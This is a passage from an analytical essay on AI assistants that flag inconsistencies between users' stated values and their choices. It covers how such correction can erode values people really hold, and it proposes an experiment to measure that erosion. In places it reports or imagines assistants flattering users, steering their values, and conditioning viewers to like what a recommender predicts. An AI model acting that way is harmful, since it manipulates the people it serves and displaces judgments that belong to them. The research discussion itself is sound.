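Sharma and colleagues found no case among the 1.5 million conversations in which a user's value judgment had clearly become distorted. But they could recognise one only if the user showed it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret, so they would have missed anyone who didn't notice that their values had shifted. The study therefore shows how often people put themselves in a position where an assistant could displace their values, but not how often that happened.

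In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations with signs that a distorted judgment had actually occurred received a lower share than average, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs.

This matters because developers train assistants on people's ratings, and could end up rewarding assistants for giving verdicts. To check, Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict which responses people will prefer and are used to train assistants. On 360 prompts designed to draw an assistant into taking over a user's judgment, the model did little to encourage or discourage this behavior.

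Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, though only by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The results may also differ because these participants were working through tasks for pay, whereas someone who asks Claude to judge her partner chose to ask and may be pleased to get a verdict.

### How consistent are the assistants?

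If an assistant is going to point out people's inconsistencies, it matters whether its own judgments are consistent. The early evidence was encouraging. In their 2023 study of GPT, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, divide 100 points between two goods at changing prices. They ran 100 rounds of 25 choices for each of four kinds of decision and scored them with Afriat's index, on which 1 is perfectly consistent. They then repeated the test with the prices reworded and with a list of 11 options to choose from:

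| Type of choice | People, standard version | GPT, standard version | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, list of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing with a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT was more consistent than people on the standard version, but it lost much of that consistency when the same choices looked different, and people's scores fell by less. This is a serious weakness in an assistant meant to detect when wording has changed someone's answer.

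GPT's choices were also more uniform than people's. When it shared money with a stranger, it gave its own payment a weight of 0.51, where 1 is complete selfishness and 0.5 treats both equally. The human average was 0.74, and individuals varied much more. When Chen and colleagues told GPT to answer as, for example, a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education, its choices hardly changed. Some of the uniformity came from the settings, which minimized the randomness of GPT's answers. With more randomness, some of its preferences varied more, but its consistency stayed high.

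High consistency therefore doesn't qualify an assistant to set the standard for its users. A program that always spent half its budget on each of two goods would score a perfect 1, whatever its users wanted. If it treated choices that differed from its own as errors, it would be correcting people for having different tastes.

More recent tests have found other kinds of inconsistency, but they used different models and measures, so they don't show whether assistants are improving. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three small open models on moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, they wrote three prompts that appealed to the same moral theory in different words. They then translated the answers into formal logic to look for conflicts. The answers conflicted in 25% of pairs when the prompts appealed to moral duties and in 22% when they appealed to consequences.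 The highest rate was 78%, for duty-based prompts about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband.

These rates probably overstate how often the models contradicted themselves. One prompt about the mother described lying as a breach of duty and asked whether "this" was morally correct. Another asked the same about telling her the truth, so the two answers ought to differ. Nokhiz and colleagues also found a conflict between an answer that based the decision on motives and consequences and one that required weighing honesty against harm, though someone could easily believe both. Each rate for a single model and dilemma depends on just three pairs of answers. The models are also much smaller than those behind popular assistants.

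In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a test that is more relevant to an assistant that tracks what its user wants. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels: how much the person would pay for an option, and how much the price of one option would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another.

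Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $200 for hotel room A and $260 for room B. The listed prices are $150 and $180, so A is $50 below the user's limit and B is $80 below. The user should prefer B until its price rises by $30. But when the model compares the rooms directly, it estimates that B would have to be $10 cheaper to be as good a deal as A. No single set of values for the two rooms fits both estimates.

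Ford and colleagues found large conflicts between the models' answers, particularly between answers to the two kinds of question. They averaged repeated answers to each question, so random variation alone doesn't explain the conflicts. People might well fail this test too. Ford and colleagues also assume that an option is worth its value minus its price, which may not hold for someone who resents paying a lot for anything.

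Even so, the result raises a practical problem for any assistant that looks for inconsistencies in its user. It might estimate from one kind of question that the mother values a free Sunday at $300, and from another that she would give it up for $150. She may not have answered either question herself. If so, and the assistant told her that her preferences conflicted, it would be reporting a conflict between its own two estimates.

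## When does removing an inconsistency destroy a value that was really held?

Even when an inconsistency is really the user's own, removing it can harm her. Suppose the mother turns down the Sunday shifts. If she does so because she had lost track of how many she was working, she gets back time that she wanted. But if her assistant has talked her out of caring about her work, she has lost something, even though her schedule is the same in both cases. Value erosion occurs when an assistant's influence causes a person to lose a value that she really held and would not, on reflection, have given up. To recognise it, we need a way to tell which values she really held.

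### Four tests

The best-known test is whether the person endorses the value when she thinks about it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. Because he rejects the craving, it is in an important sense not his own, however strong it is. Gerald Dworkin later similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them.

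This definition works well for cravings, but it fails for Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) discusses Huck as someone who acts on a way of valuing things that he doesn't yet endorse or fully understand. If we asked Huck to reflect, he would probably disown his loyalty to Jim. An assistant that talked him out of that loyalty wouldn't count as eroding a value, so the definition is too narrow for people whose feelings are better than their principles.

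Another test is whether the value lasts, though this can mislead in both directions. Lasting values are easier to tell apart from moods, and an assistant with years of records could look for them. But a father already loves his week-old daughter, and no record of that goes back further than a week. And a man who has said for twenty years that he wants to write a novel, and has never minded not writing it, may only be saying it out of habit.

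Economists often judge what a person values by what they will give up for it. Someone who turns down $300 to keep a Sunday free for family gives better evidence of valuing family life than someone who just praises it. But what people can give up depends on what they have. A cleaner who can't pay her rent without the Sunday shift may value the day more than a lawyer who declines one and barely notices the money. People also give up a lot for things they never decided to care about. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits on a long-planned holiday in Europe with a friend. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goals. Nguyen suspects that they never consciously ranked steps above art or friendship.

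John Christman's test roughly counts a value as a person's own if she wouldn't reject it after learning how she acquired it, as long as nothing prevents her from thinking clearly about that. A simpler version counts only values acquired without manipulation. Suppose a girl took up the piano because her parents lied to her about her grandmother's dying wish, and she discovers the lie at forty, after a life full of music. The simpler version implies that her love of music isn't really hers, which is hard to believe. Christman's version can avoid this result, because she may be glad that she learned to play despite the lie. But because it relies on her reflection, it has the same problem with Huck.

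Failing one of these tests is therefore poor evidence that a value isn't real. Passing several is better evidence that it is, since the tests make mistakes for different reasons. An assistant that used only one test would be most dangerous to the people that test misjudges. Relying on reflection, it might argue Huck out of his loyalty. Relying on spending, it might conclude that the cleaner doesn't care about her Sundays.

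### When the value that is easier to explain wins

Asking people to reflect can also change what they prefer. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate five strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others gave reasons for their choice of university major. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, ratings by students who hadn't analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who had.

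In a second experiment, 243 students read about nine psychology courses. Some wrote down reasons for and against taking each course, and others rated how each piece of information affected their interest. Both groups were less likely than a control group to register for the courses that earlier students had rated highly. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, an online summary of the paper, rating every detail did more harm than giving reasons. The students who gave reasons differed significantly from the control group in which courses they signed up for, but not in how they rated them.

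But disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't a mistake if you enjoy the jam. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore measured how people felt about their own choices. In the experiment, 43 female students looked at a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of them first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. All of them then chose a poster to take home, with nobody watching. Of those who hadn't written reasons, 95% took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had.

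A researcher phoned the students an average of about three and a half weeks later. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied. On a combined measure that included whether they had hung the poster up, they scored 0.26 standardised units below the average, and the others scored 0.26 above.

Wilson and colleagues think this happened because it is hard to say what makes a Monet appealing and easy to say something nice about a funny cat. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, then adopted the opinion that their reasons supported. Their usual taste returned once they had the poster at home and had stopped analysing it. This explanation fits less well with the students who gave reasons but still took an art poster. They also seemed less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons, even though their analysis hadn't led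 them to choose a humorous one. These groups are too small to support much of a conclusion.

Psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks point out in The MIT Press Reader that most students in the jam experiment tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have mixed them up. In an early version, students who gave reasons straight after each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but only five students did this. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions*, Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) had 153 students rate four apartments and found that spending four minutes listing reasons made no significant difference to the ratings. *On making the right choice*, which combined a meta-analysis with a large replication attempt, found no reliable support for the bolder theory that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought.

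People may also know more about their own choices than Wilson's work suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then report how much each of nine features had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice.

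But the researchers presented the homes, films and apartments as lists of features, so the relevant considerations were already in words. People judging a painting have to find the words themselves. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* adds that a poster's only purpose is to please its owner, so an immediate feeling about it is a good guide. The danger is probably greatest for values that people feel clearly but can't describe well.

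These include much of what matters in the weekend case. If the assistant asks the mother why she keeps accepting shifts, she can easily answer that overtime pays the school fees and her manager depends on her. She would find it harder to say what is good about a Sunday on which she and her daughter do nothing in particular. She might conclude that Sundays matter less to her than she had thought, and believe she has learned something about herself. The bias could run the other way for someone who enjoys their job more than bath time, because "family comes first" is easier to defend.

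The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti describes a tension between this research and Richard Moran's view that people gain authority over their attitudes by forming them for reasons. Both sides may be partly right. If the mother reasons her way to a new view of Sundays, that view can be her own even though she didn't hold it before. Her endorsement would then be sincere, but we couldn't tell from it whether she had lost anything.

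### When a number replaces the value

An assistant can also replace a value with something easier to count. Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when people whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming, encounter a simplified version of those values, often a score or a ranking. The simplified version comes to dominate their decisions, and they don't adapt it to their own lives.

Nguyen's main example comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools, applicants had to choose between schools with different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or helping poor communities. Comparing them often made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to assume they should get into the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked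 one.

People can miss this change because they may go on describing their values as they always did. An academic might say she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge her papers by how often others cite them. Nguyen calls this application capture. The mother's assistant could cause it by turning "family comes first" into a target of two free Sundays a month and congratulating her when she meets it. She would still say that family comes first. But if she spends both Sundays answering emails next to her daughter, then misses a school play because it falls on a Wednesday, she is now pursuing the target instead of what she originally meant.

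Using a number isn't always capture. Someone who wants to feel fitter can count steps for a few months, ask herself whether she feels any better, and stop counting if she doesn't. She is still judging the step count by her fuller idea of health.

Many people welcome capture because a score motivates them, which makes it harder to explain what is wrong with it. Nguyen once argued that capture violates autonomy, but dropped that argument after considering how much of anyone's values comes from other people. Nguyen's current argument is about how well a value fits the person who holds it. Nguyen took up rock climbing and tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, which led to exhaustion and dread. Looking for elegant routes and climbing them with control was far more rewarding. People improve their values by living with them and noticing when they are bored or absorbed, and someone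 who adopts a ready-made value and never adjusts it misses that improvement.

This argument also applies when no existing value is eroded. An applicant who follows the rankings without ever having worked out what she wanted from law school misses a chance to form her own values. Nguyen also accepts that value capture can do more good than harm, as it might for someone who would otherwise not exercise at all.

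### When the assistant treats one side as fixed

To correct an inconsistency, an assistant has to keep something fixed and change the rest, just as the cancer patient could satisfy the consistency test by changing any one of her three answers. Software that learns from behaviour usually treats behaviour as fixed. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) uses a film service to explain a problem that the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin identified. Suppose the service recommends a film that a viewer only moderately enjoys. It could revise its estimate of her taste, or it could keep recommending similar films until she gets used to them, since people often come to like what they see repeatedly. Either way, its predictions improve. An assistant that drafts the mother's calendar could likewise improve its predictions by getting her used to the schedules it drafts.

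An assistant that keeps a user's stated values fixed runs a different risk, because she may have stated them long ago. Lang calls this the anchoring problem, and imagines a personalised adviser that builds one model of its user as she is and another of who she wants to be, then gives advice meant to close the gap. Suppose it has modelled her as a lapsed vegetarian who wants to give up meat again, and she asks whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host. The adviser reminds her of her aspiration, and she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in its description.

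The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value and be disowning it because she has found it hard to live by. If the adviser keeps to its old model of her, which Lang calls dropping anchor, it will ignore real changes of mind. If it accepts whatever she says today, which Lang calls chasing the horizon, it will help her make excuses.

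Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks what has changed, and expects a fuller explanation if the change is large, sudden and poorly motivated. The user only has to prove that her new values are now hers, not that they are good. Her feelings also provide clues. If she feels that she has betrayed herself, she probably still holds the old value, but if it now seems foreign to her, she probably no longer holds it. Lang admits that these clues can mislead, since Huck felt guilty about helping Jim.

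A more serious difficulty is that the user must explain herself before the adviser will update its model of her. People often can't explain a change of heart, and the poster experiment suggests that the explanations they do find may favour whatever is easiest to say. When no clear answer emerges, Lang wants the adviser to leave its models as they are until it learns more. This is a cautious way to treat sudden whims, but it also means that the adviser will, by default, keep its old model of a user who can't explain how she has changed.

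### The same correction in three cases

The effect of a correction on the mother depends on why her calendar conflicts with what she said:

| Why she works weekends | The assistant persuades her to turn down Sunday shifts | The assistant persuades her to stop putting family first |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight: she agreed to one weekend at a time and never added them up | She gets back time that she wanted | She gives up a value she still holds |
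| Standing conflict: she cares deeply about her daughter and about her work | She may come to see her work as a distraction | She may come to see missed Sundays as no loss |
| Changed priority: her daughter has grown up and her work now matters more | An old statement overrules what she now values | Her description of herself catches up with her |

In a standing conflict, turning down the shifts needn't erode either value. She can't be in two places on Sunday, and she may be right to stay at home. The damage comes if she also accepts that working weekends was a lapse from her real values, because she then has no reason to regret the project she dropped or to look for another way to do it. The four tests wouldn't help the assistant choose a side for her. She endorses both values, has held both for years and has made sacrifices for each, and neither came from manipulation.

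When her priorities have changed, stability and her own reflection give different answers. She has held "family comes first" for longer, so an assistant that relied on stability would favour it over her new priorities. Her reflection is a better guide, provided she can recognise the change and isn't just tired after a bad week with her daughter.

### Consistency and moral reform

Demands for consistency have also done a great deal of good. In 1848 the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls reworded the American Declaration of Independence to state that all men *and women* are created equal. Four years later Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave. Both appealed to a principle their listeners already professed and showed that those listeners were making an exception to it. Helping slaveholders to live with their mixed values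 would have harmed the people they enslaved.

The same is true on a smaller scale. A manager may say she hires on merit but mark down applicants with foreign names. Although Wilson and colleagues have doubts about introspection, they say that having people examine the reasons behind racial prejudice would be beneficial, even if their feelings changed only temporarily.

But consistency doesn't determine which of two conflicting beliefs a person should give up. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, also resolved the contradiction between equality and slavery, by saying that the founders had been wrong to assume the races were equal and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. His position was more consistent than that of a slaveholder who admired the Declaration, but it was worse. Huck could have made himself consistent by handing Jim over. Douglass's demand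 had a better result because he was right about slavery and argued openly that it should end. An assistant that tries to correct prejudice therefore also needs to make a moral judgment, and can't present its correction as only removing an inconsistency.

Lang hopes that self-examination will weaken bad values without the adviser taking a side. This depends on bad values surviving scrutiny less well than good ones, and Lang offers no evidence that they do. Stephens, for example, held bad values that he had evidently thought about. Lang also considers having the adviser refuse to work with the most repugnant values, which would make it less neutral.

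The reply about direction is a reason not to choose a side for someone in the name of consistency, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about the conflict. Whether someone really holds a value also matters less when other people suffer the consequences. The manager may have held her prejudice for decades, endorse it and lose good staff because of it. It would then pass every test of whether it is really hers, but that wouldn't make it worth protecting. The applicants she turns away can't object, because they have no part in her conversations with her assistant. The mother's daughter is in a similar but milder position. If her mother has simply lost track of the weekends, an assistant that politely says nothing leaves the daughter to suffer some of the consequences.

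### When there is no earlier value to preserve

Some choices can't erode a value because the person hasn't formed one yet. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice hard when the options are "on a par", meaning that we can compare them but neither is better and they aren't equally good. In Villiger's example, a person could become a physician and help others, or become a philosopher and pursue truth. If the careers are on a par, the reasons she already has won't determine which to choose. Chang thinks she can then commit to one by putting herself behind some feature of it, which gives her a new reason to choose it. She can also drift, which means picking one without making such a commitment.

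Villiger argues that AI can help people commit. While talking to a chatbot, a user may realise that she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. Even if that thought first appeared in the chatbot's text, it can become her own reason once she recognises and adopts it. Becoming a physician just because the chatbot recommended it wouldn't count as a commitment. This distinction may be hard to apply in practice. Villiger assumes that the user is rational and the AI system unbiased, but a real user who has just deferred to a fluent suggestion could easily believe that she has made a commitment.

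Behaviour alone doesn't reveal the difference either. Someone who has committed to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, as if she had always preferred it. Someone who drifts may play tennis one week and football the next, as if she were indifferent. An assistant could mistake the first person's decision for a long-standing preference, and wrongly tell the second that her choices conflict.

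Other choices change the person who makes them. L. A. Paul calls these transformative, and the usual example is becoming a parent. People can't know what parenthood will be like for them until they experience it, and it may also change what they care about. Someone who loved parties may come to prefer evenings at home. Standard decision theory doesn't determine how much weight a person should give now to values she may have later. One proposal is to learn from people who already have children, and an AI system could collect far more of their reports than she could. Villiger replies that these reports aren't enough, because utility has no natural zero or unit. She can't interpret a number for how much another parent values the experience unless she can match that parent's scale to her own.

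Suppose the mother told her assistant while pregnant that she would return to full-time work after three months, but when the time comes she wants to stay at home. The assistant would be wrong to treat the plan as her real value and the new wish as a lapse, because she made the plan without knowing what the options would be like. It would be equally wrong to say that she had always wanted to stay at home. She may have no settled view for a while, and an assistant that pressed her for one could end up creating it. Once she commits to a way of dividing her life between her daughter and her work, she has a value that a later correction could destroy, even if she didn't have it before her daughter was born.

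## How could the loss of held values be measured?

Scores for consistency and values congruence can rise even when a user has lost a value she held. Suppose one mother turns down Sunday shifts because she had lost count of them, and another does so because her assistant has talked her out of caring about her work. Their calendars end up the same, so both scores rise by the same amount for each mother. Asking them whether they are satisfied won't help much either, because user ratings in Rahman and colleagues' experiment didn't reveal whose values had shifted.

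To tell the mothers apart, researchers would have to know what each valued before using the assistant, what she would value now if she had never used it, and what she thinks of the change once she knows how it happened. A single study could collect all three. The design proposed below combines instruments that researchers have already used separately.

### Before the assistant is involved

Each participant first lists several commitments that are specific enough to check, such as "I keep two Sundays a month free for my daughter, even when overtime is available" rather than "Family comes first." She rates the importance of each commitment from 0 to 100 and says whether she wants to keep holding it. She then makes a series of choices about her own life, such as between a free Sunday and $200. She also completes the Schwartz questionnaire, which could pick up a shift in broad priorities that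 she didn't think to list.

She does all this twice, a few weeks apart, because people's answers vary even when nothing has happened to them, as the students' answers did in Benjamin and colleagues' study. With a single baseline, researchers would mistake much of this variation for the assistant's influence. A commitment counts as held only if the person rates it highly and endorses it both times.

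Researchers can also use the two baselines to decide how large a change must be to count. If ratings of the same commitment typically differ by about 10 points between occasions, a later fall of 8 points is weak evidence of a real change. Researchers might count a commitment as lost only if its rating falls by more than 20 points or the person stops endorsing it. They should set this rule before they see any results.

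People who answer the same questionnaire twice may remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Rahman and colleagues' three short versions of the Schwartz questionnaire avoid this, because nobody rates the same portrait twice. In a first trial with 100 people, the average correlation between the versions was 0.79. That is high enough for comparing groups, but probably too low for judging one person.

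### Four groups

The researchers next look for conflicts between each person's commitments and her choices. They do this for everyone, including people who will never hear about their conflicts, so that they can compare like with like. They then assign people at random to four groups:

1. No assistant. People only answer the later questionnaires.
2. A chance to reconsider. People see some of their earlier answers and can change them, but nobody mentions a conflict.
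3. Neutral flagging. An assistant shows them the conflict without taking a side.
4. Recommended repair. An assistant advises them how to remove the conflict.

In the fourth group, a coin toss decides which side the assistant treats as fixed. It might tell one mother that she has put family first and should turn down the shifts, and another in the same situation that she keeps choosing the shifts and should stop describing family as her first priority. The arguments should be equally long and confident. In the flagging group, a coin toss decides which side the assistant mentions first, since even the order could act as a hint.

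All participants answer the questions again immediately, and once more about six weeks later without the assistant. Both measurements are necessary because some shifts in earlier experiments disappeared by the next task, while others lasted for weeks.

In the last step, the researchers show each person her original and current answers, explain what the assistant did, and tell her that it gave other people the opposite advice. For each change, she can keep the new answer, go back to the old one, or say she isn't sure. People who worked without an assistant review their own changes in the same way. Herweg and colleagues' revision stage is a good model because it let people change either side of a conflict. The researchers should also include some answers that never changed, as placebo revisions.

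### Counting the losses

A simple measure of erosion follows from this design. Let *h* be the number of commitments that people in a group held at baseline, and *d* the number of those that they had lost six weeks later and disowned losing after disclosure. The erosion caused by an assistant is the difference between its users and the people who had no assistant:

erosion = *d*<sub>assistant</sub>/*h*<sub>assistant</sub> − *d*<sub>none</sub>/*h*<sub>none</sub>

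The subtraction matters because people lose commitments for many reasons unrelated to an assistant, such as a new job or a bad month.

The following numbers are invented. Each group has 200 people with five held commitments each:

| | No assistant | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that fit stated commitments, before | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Choices that fit stated commitments, six weeks later | 72% | 85% | 85% |
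| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | – | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Commitments held at baseline | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost six weeks later | 60 | 90 | 180 |
| Lost, and disowned after disclosure | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| Erosion | – | 1 point | 9 points |

The two assistants look equally good on consistency and satisfaction alone. But for every 1,000 commitments, Assistant B's users lost about 90 more that they wanted back than people without an assistant did. B probably made its users more consistent partly by persuading them to give up commitments that didn't fit, whereas A mostly helped its users act on commitments they kept.

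### What different results would mean

If people who reconsider their answers without seeing a flag become as consistent as those who see one, the flag adds little. If flagging raises consistency further with almost no erosion, and the order in which the two sides are presented makes no difference, it probably helps people find their own mistakes. A change that appears immediately but is gone after six weeks isn't lasting erosion, though someone could have acted on it in the meantime, for example by resigning from a job.

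The most informative result would be that people's final values depend on whether the assistant treated their stated priorities or their calendars as fixed. Suppose that 200 people in the recommendation group put family ahead of work at both baselines. The assistant treats that statement as fixed for 100 of them, and 90 still put family first six weeks later. It treats the calendar as fixed for the other 100, and only 60 still do. A coin toss decided who went into each half, so the halves should have been similar at the start, and the final priorities of at least roughly 30 people in 100 depended on the toss. If the assistant had only been helping people discover what they already valued, about the same number in each half should still have put family first.

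The gap alone doesn't show which half was harmed. If 88 in 100 people without an assistant still put family first, most of the change came from treating the calendar as fixed. But the other half may have lost something this comparison leaves out, since some of those mothers also cared deeply about their work. The researchers therefore need to count commitments on both sides of every conflict.

A gap among people who had no settled priority at baseline would mean that the assistant had helped to form a value, which may deserve scrutiny but isn't erosion. Finding no gap wouldn't rule out erosion, because both versions could push people the same way, as the three assistants that Rahman and colleagues tested did. Only a comparison with the no-assistant group would show a shared effect.

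### Standing by an answer you never gave

The measure depends on people recognising a loss. Experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for another, give good reason to doubt that people always can. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements, such as one about whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. They then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. A hidden slip of paper had reversed two of the statements, so a person who had opposed surveillance now seemed to support it.

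Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with stronger views noticed more often, but even when they had picked the most extreme rating, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that participants had no real views to begin with, because that would imply that half of Sweden has no articulated view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Similarly, if researchers in the proposed study refused to count any commitment that a person can be talked out of, they could never find erosion.

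The false answers can also last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people rate political proposals on a tablet, and secretly moved two of each person's answers across the middle of the scale. People accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. A week later, they placed 41% of the accepted answers on the false side, while 12% of untouched answers had crossed the middle. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people were less confident about the answers they let pass. Including the altered answers that people corrected, about 26% had crossed the middle after a week, still more than twice the rate for untouched answers. Among the accepted answers, views shifted further when people had to give reasons for them. An experiment with 232 more people produced the same pattern.

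This is a serious problem for the disclosure step. A mother who has spent six weeks explaining to friends why her work matters more may sincerely stand by her new priority, and the measure would record no erosion. It could miss the deepest losses, in which the assistant has changed the judgment she uses to assess the change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems should keep changes in people's values "reflectively endorsed". This requirement is sensible, but an endorsement collected afterward may result from the assistant's influence.

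Choice blindness has limits, however. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, and people noticed no more than 22% of the changes. The paper's full title also mentions shifts in voting intentions, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Participants in the Argentine study were also less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. It would therefore be worth asking people at disclosure how confident they are in each answer, because low confidence might indicate that they used to hold a different view.

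People may also notice a change without objecting to it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people pick the better of two AI responses and sometimes showed them the rejected one as their choice. The participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. Few people have much at stake in comparing two unfamiliar texts, so we can learn little about values from this figure. But nine participants who had not objected to any of their swaps described the trick afterward. Silence is therefore weak evidence that someone has accepted a change, so researchers should ask directly about each one.

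Memory can't replace a written record either. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), people who had accepted false versions of their answers later tried to recall the originals, and 68% of their recollections had shifted toward the false versions. A participant therefore needs to see what she wrote at baseline. The researchers must make sure the record is accurate, because these experiments show that people will also accept a false one. An assistant that wrongly told the mother she had put work first in March could lead her to adopt that priority.

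To depend less on endorsement, the study could report a range. The lower end would count only the losses people disown, and the upper end would count all losses beyond those in the no-assistant group. In the invented example, the range is 1 to 3 points for Assistant A and 9 to 12 for Assistant B. The study could also use the coin toss again. If the two halves of the recommendation group ended up with different priorities, but nearly everyone in both halves stands by her final priority, then endorsement isn't a reliable guide to which priority was hers.

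Disclosure could also cause the opposite error. Someone who learns that an assistant steered her may be annoyed and reject a change she would otherwise have been glad to keep. To check for this, the researchers could have half the participants judge their changes before hearing what the assistant did.

### Other ways to get the wrong answer

Asking people about their values can change them. Kanwal and Tran call eliciting preferences an intervention in how people form them, and Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that just asking people to reflect on their values can change their priorities. The no-assistant group answers the same questions, so subtracting its results removes much of this effect. Some of the effect remains if writing down a commitment makes people defend it more firmly against the assistant. Some additional participants should therefore skip the first questionnaires, so researchers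 can compare their final answers with everyone else's.

When people drop a commitment because they learned something, it can look like erosion. The mother, for example, may have committed to taking every extra shift because she thought she needed the money for school fees. If the assistant points out that she has already saved enough, she may drop that commitment and be glad she did. The measure wouldn't count this as erosion, because she stands by the change, but the top of the range would include it. The researchers could ask people why they changed and check any facts they mention.

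Ratings would also miss what Nguyen calls application capture, since someone can keep rating family at 95 while her idea of it narrows to meeting a target. To detect this, the later questionnaires should include situations the assistant never discussed, such as a school play on a Wednesday.

Small amounts of erosion are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing Assistant B's 11% from the 2% in the no-assistant group, researchers would need only about 115 held commitments per group. To distinguish Assistant A's 3% from 2%, they would need about 3,800. That would take 760 people per group with five commitments each, and more in practice because one person's commitments tend to change together. The 1 point of erosion for Assistant A in the example could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues had 50 people per group, which was enough to detect a moderate shift in average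 values. But a loss of one commitment in 100 would matter a great deal if millions of people used the assistant.

Ethics would also limit the study, because people in the recommendation group might actually lose values they hold. The researchers would have to exclude commitments that people could badly damage in six weeks, such as a marriage or a recovery from addiction, and help anyone who wanted to return to their earlier views. The results would then come mostly from milder commitments and might not apply to the ones people care about most.

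### Can a model work out values from chat?

All these questionnaires take time, and an assistant already has months of its user's messages. If a model could infer her values from those messages, researchers could measure erosion without asking her anything, and an assistant could detect when it was causing it. Attempts to infer values this way have had mixed results so far.

In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted casually with a bot for about a month. A language model then filled in the Schwartz questionnaire on each person's behalf. On average, it gave the same score as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58. Some of this agreement may reflect values that most people share, such as rating caring for others above having power. When participants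 compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers.

A model's estimate of a person's values would be a dangerous baseline, as one participant's reaction shows. He had rated national security 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading the model's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." His silence didn't show that he was indifferent, but the fluent explanation led him to doubt his own answer. An assistant that measured values this way could weaken them.

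A model can at least leave a value blank when a person hasn't discussed it. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, gave their model a "no data" option because models without one scored such values too low in early tests. They analysed 79 chat logs from 18 people and built a separate profile for each relationship, such as with an adviser or a group of friends. Before seeing the profiles, participants said whether they showed more of a particular value in one relationship than in another. When they gave a definite answer, it agreed with the model 71.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The questions covered only the largest differences the model had detected, so it would probably do worse on smaller ones.

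People in the study expressed different values to different contacts, which isn't necessarily inconsistent. A mother who uses her assistant mainly to arrange shifts will show it plenty of ambition but little of her home life. If she starts a new project, the assistant may see even less about her family, and software that tracked her inferred values could report that she was losing a value when only the topic had changed.

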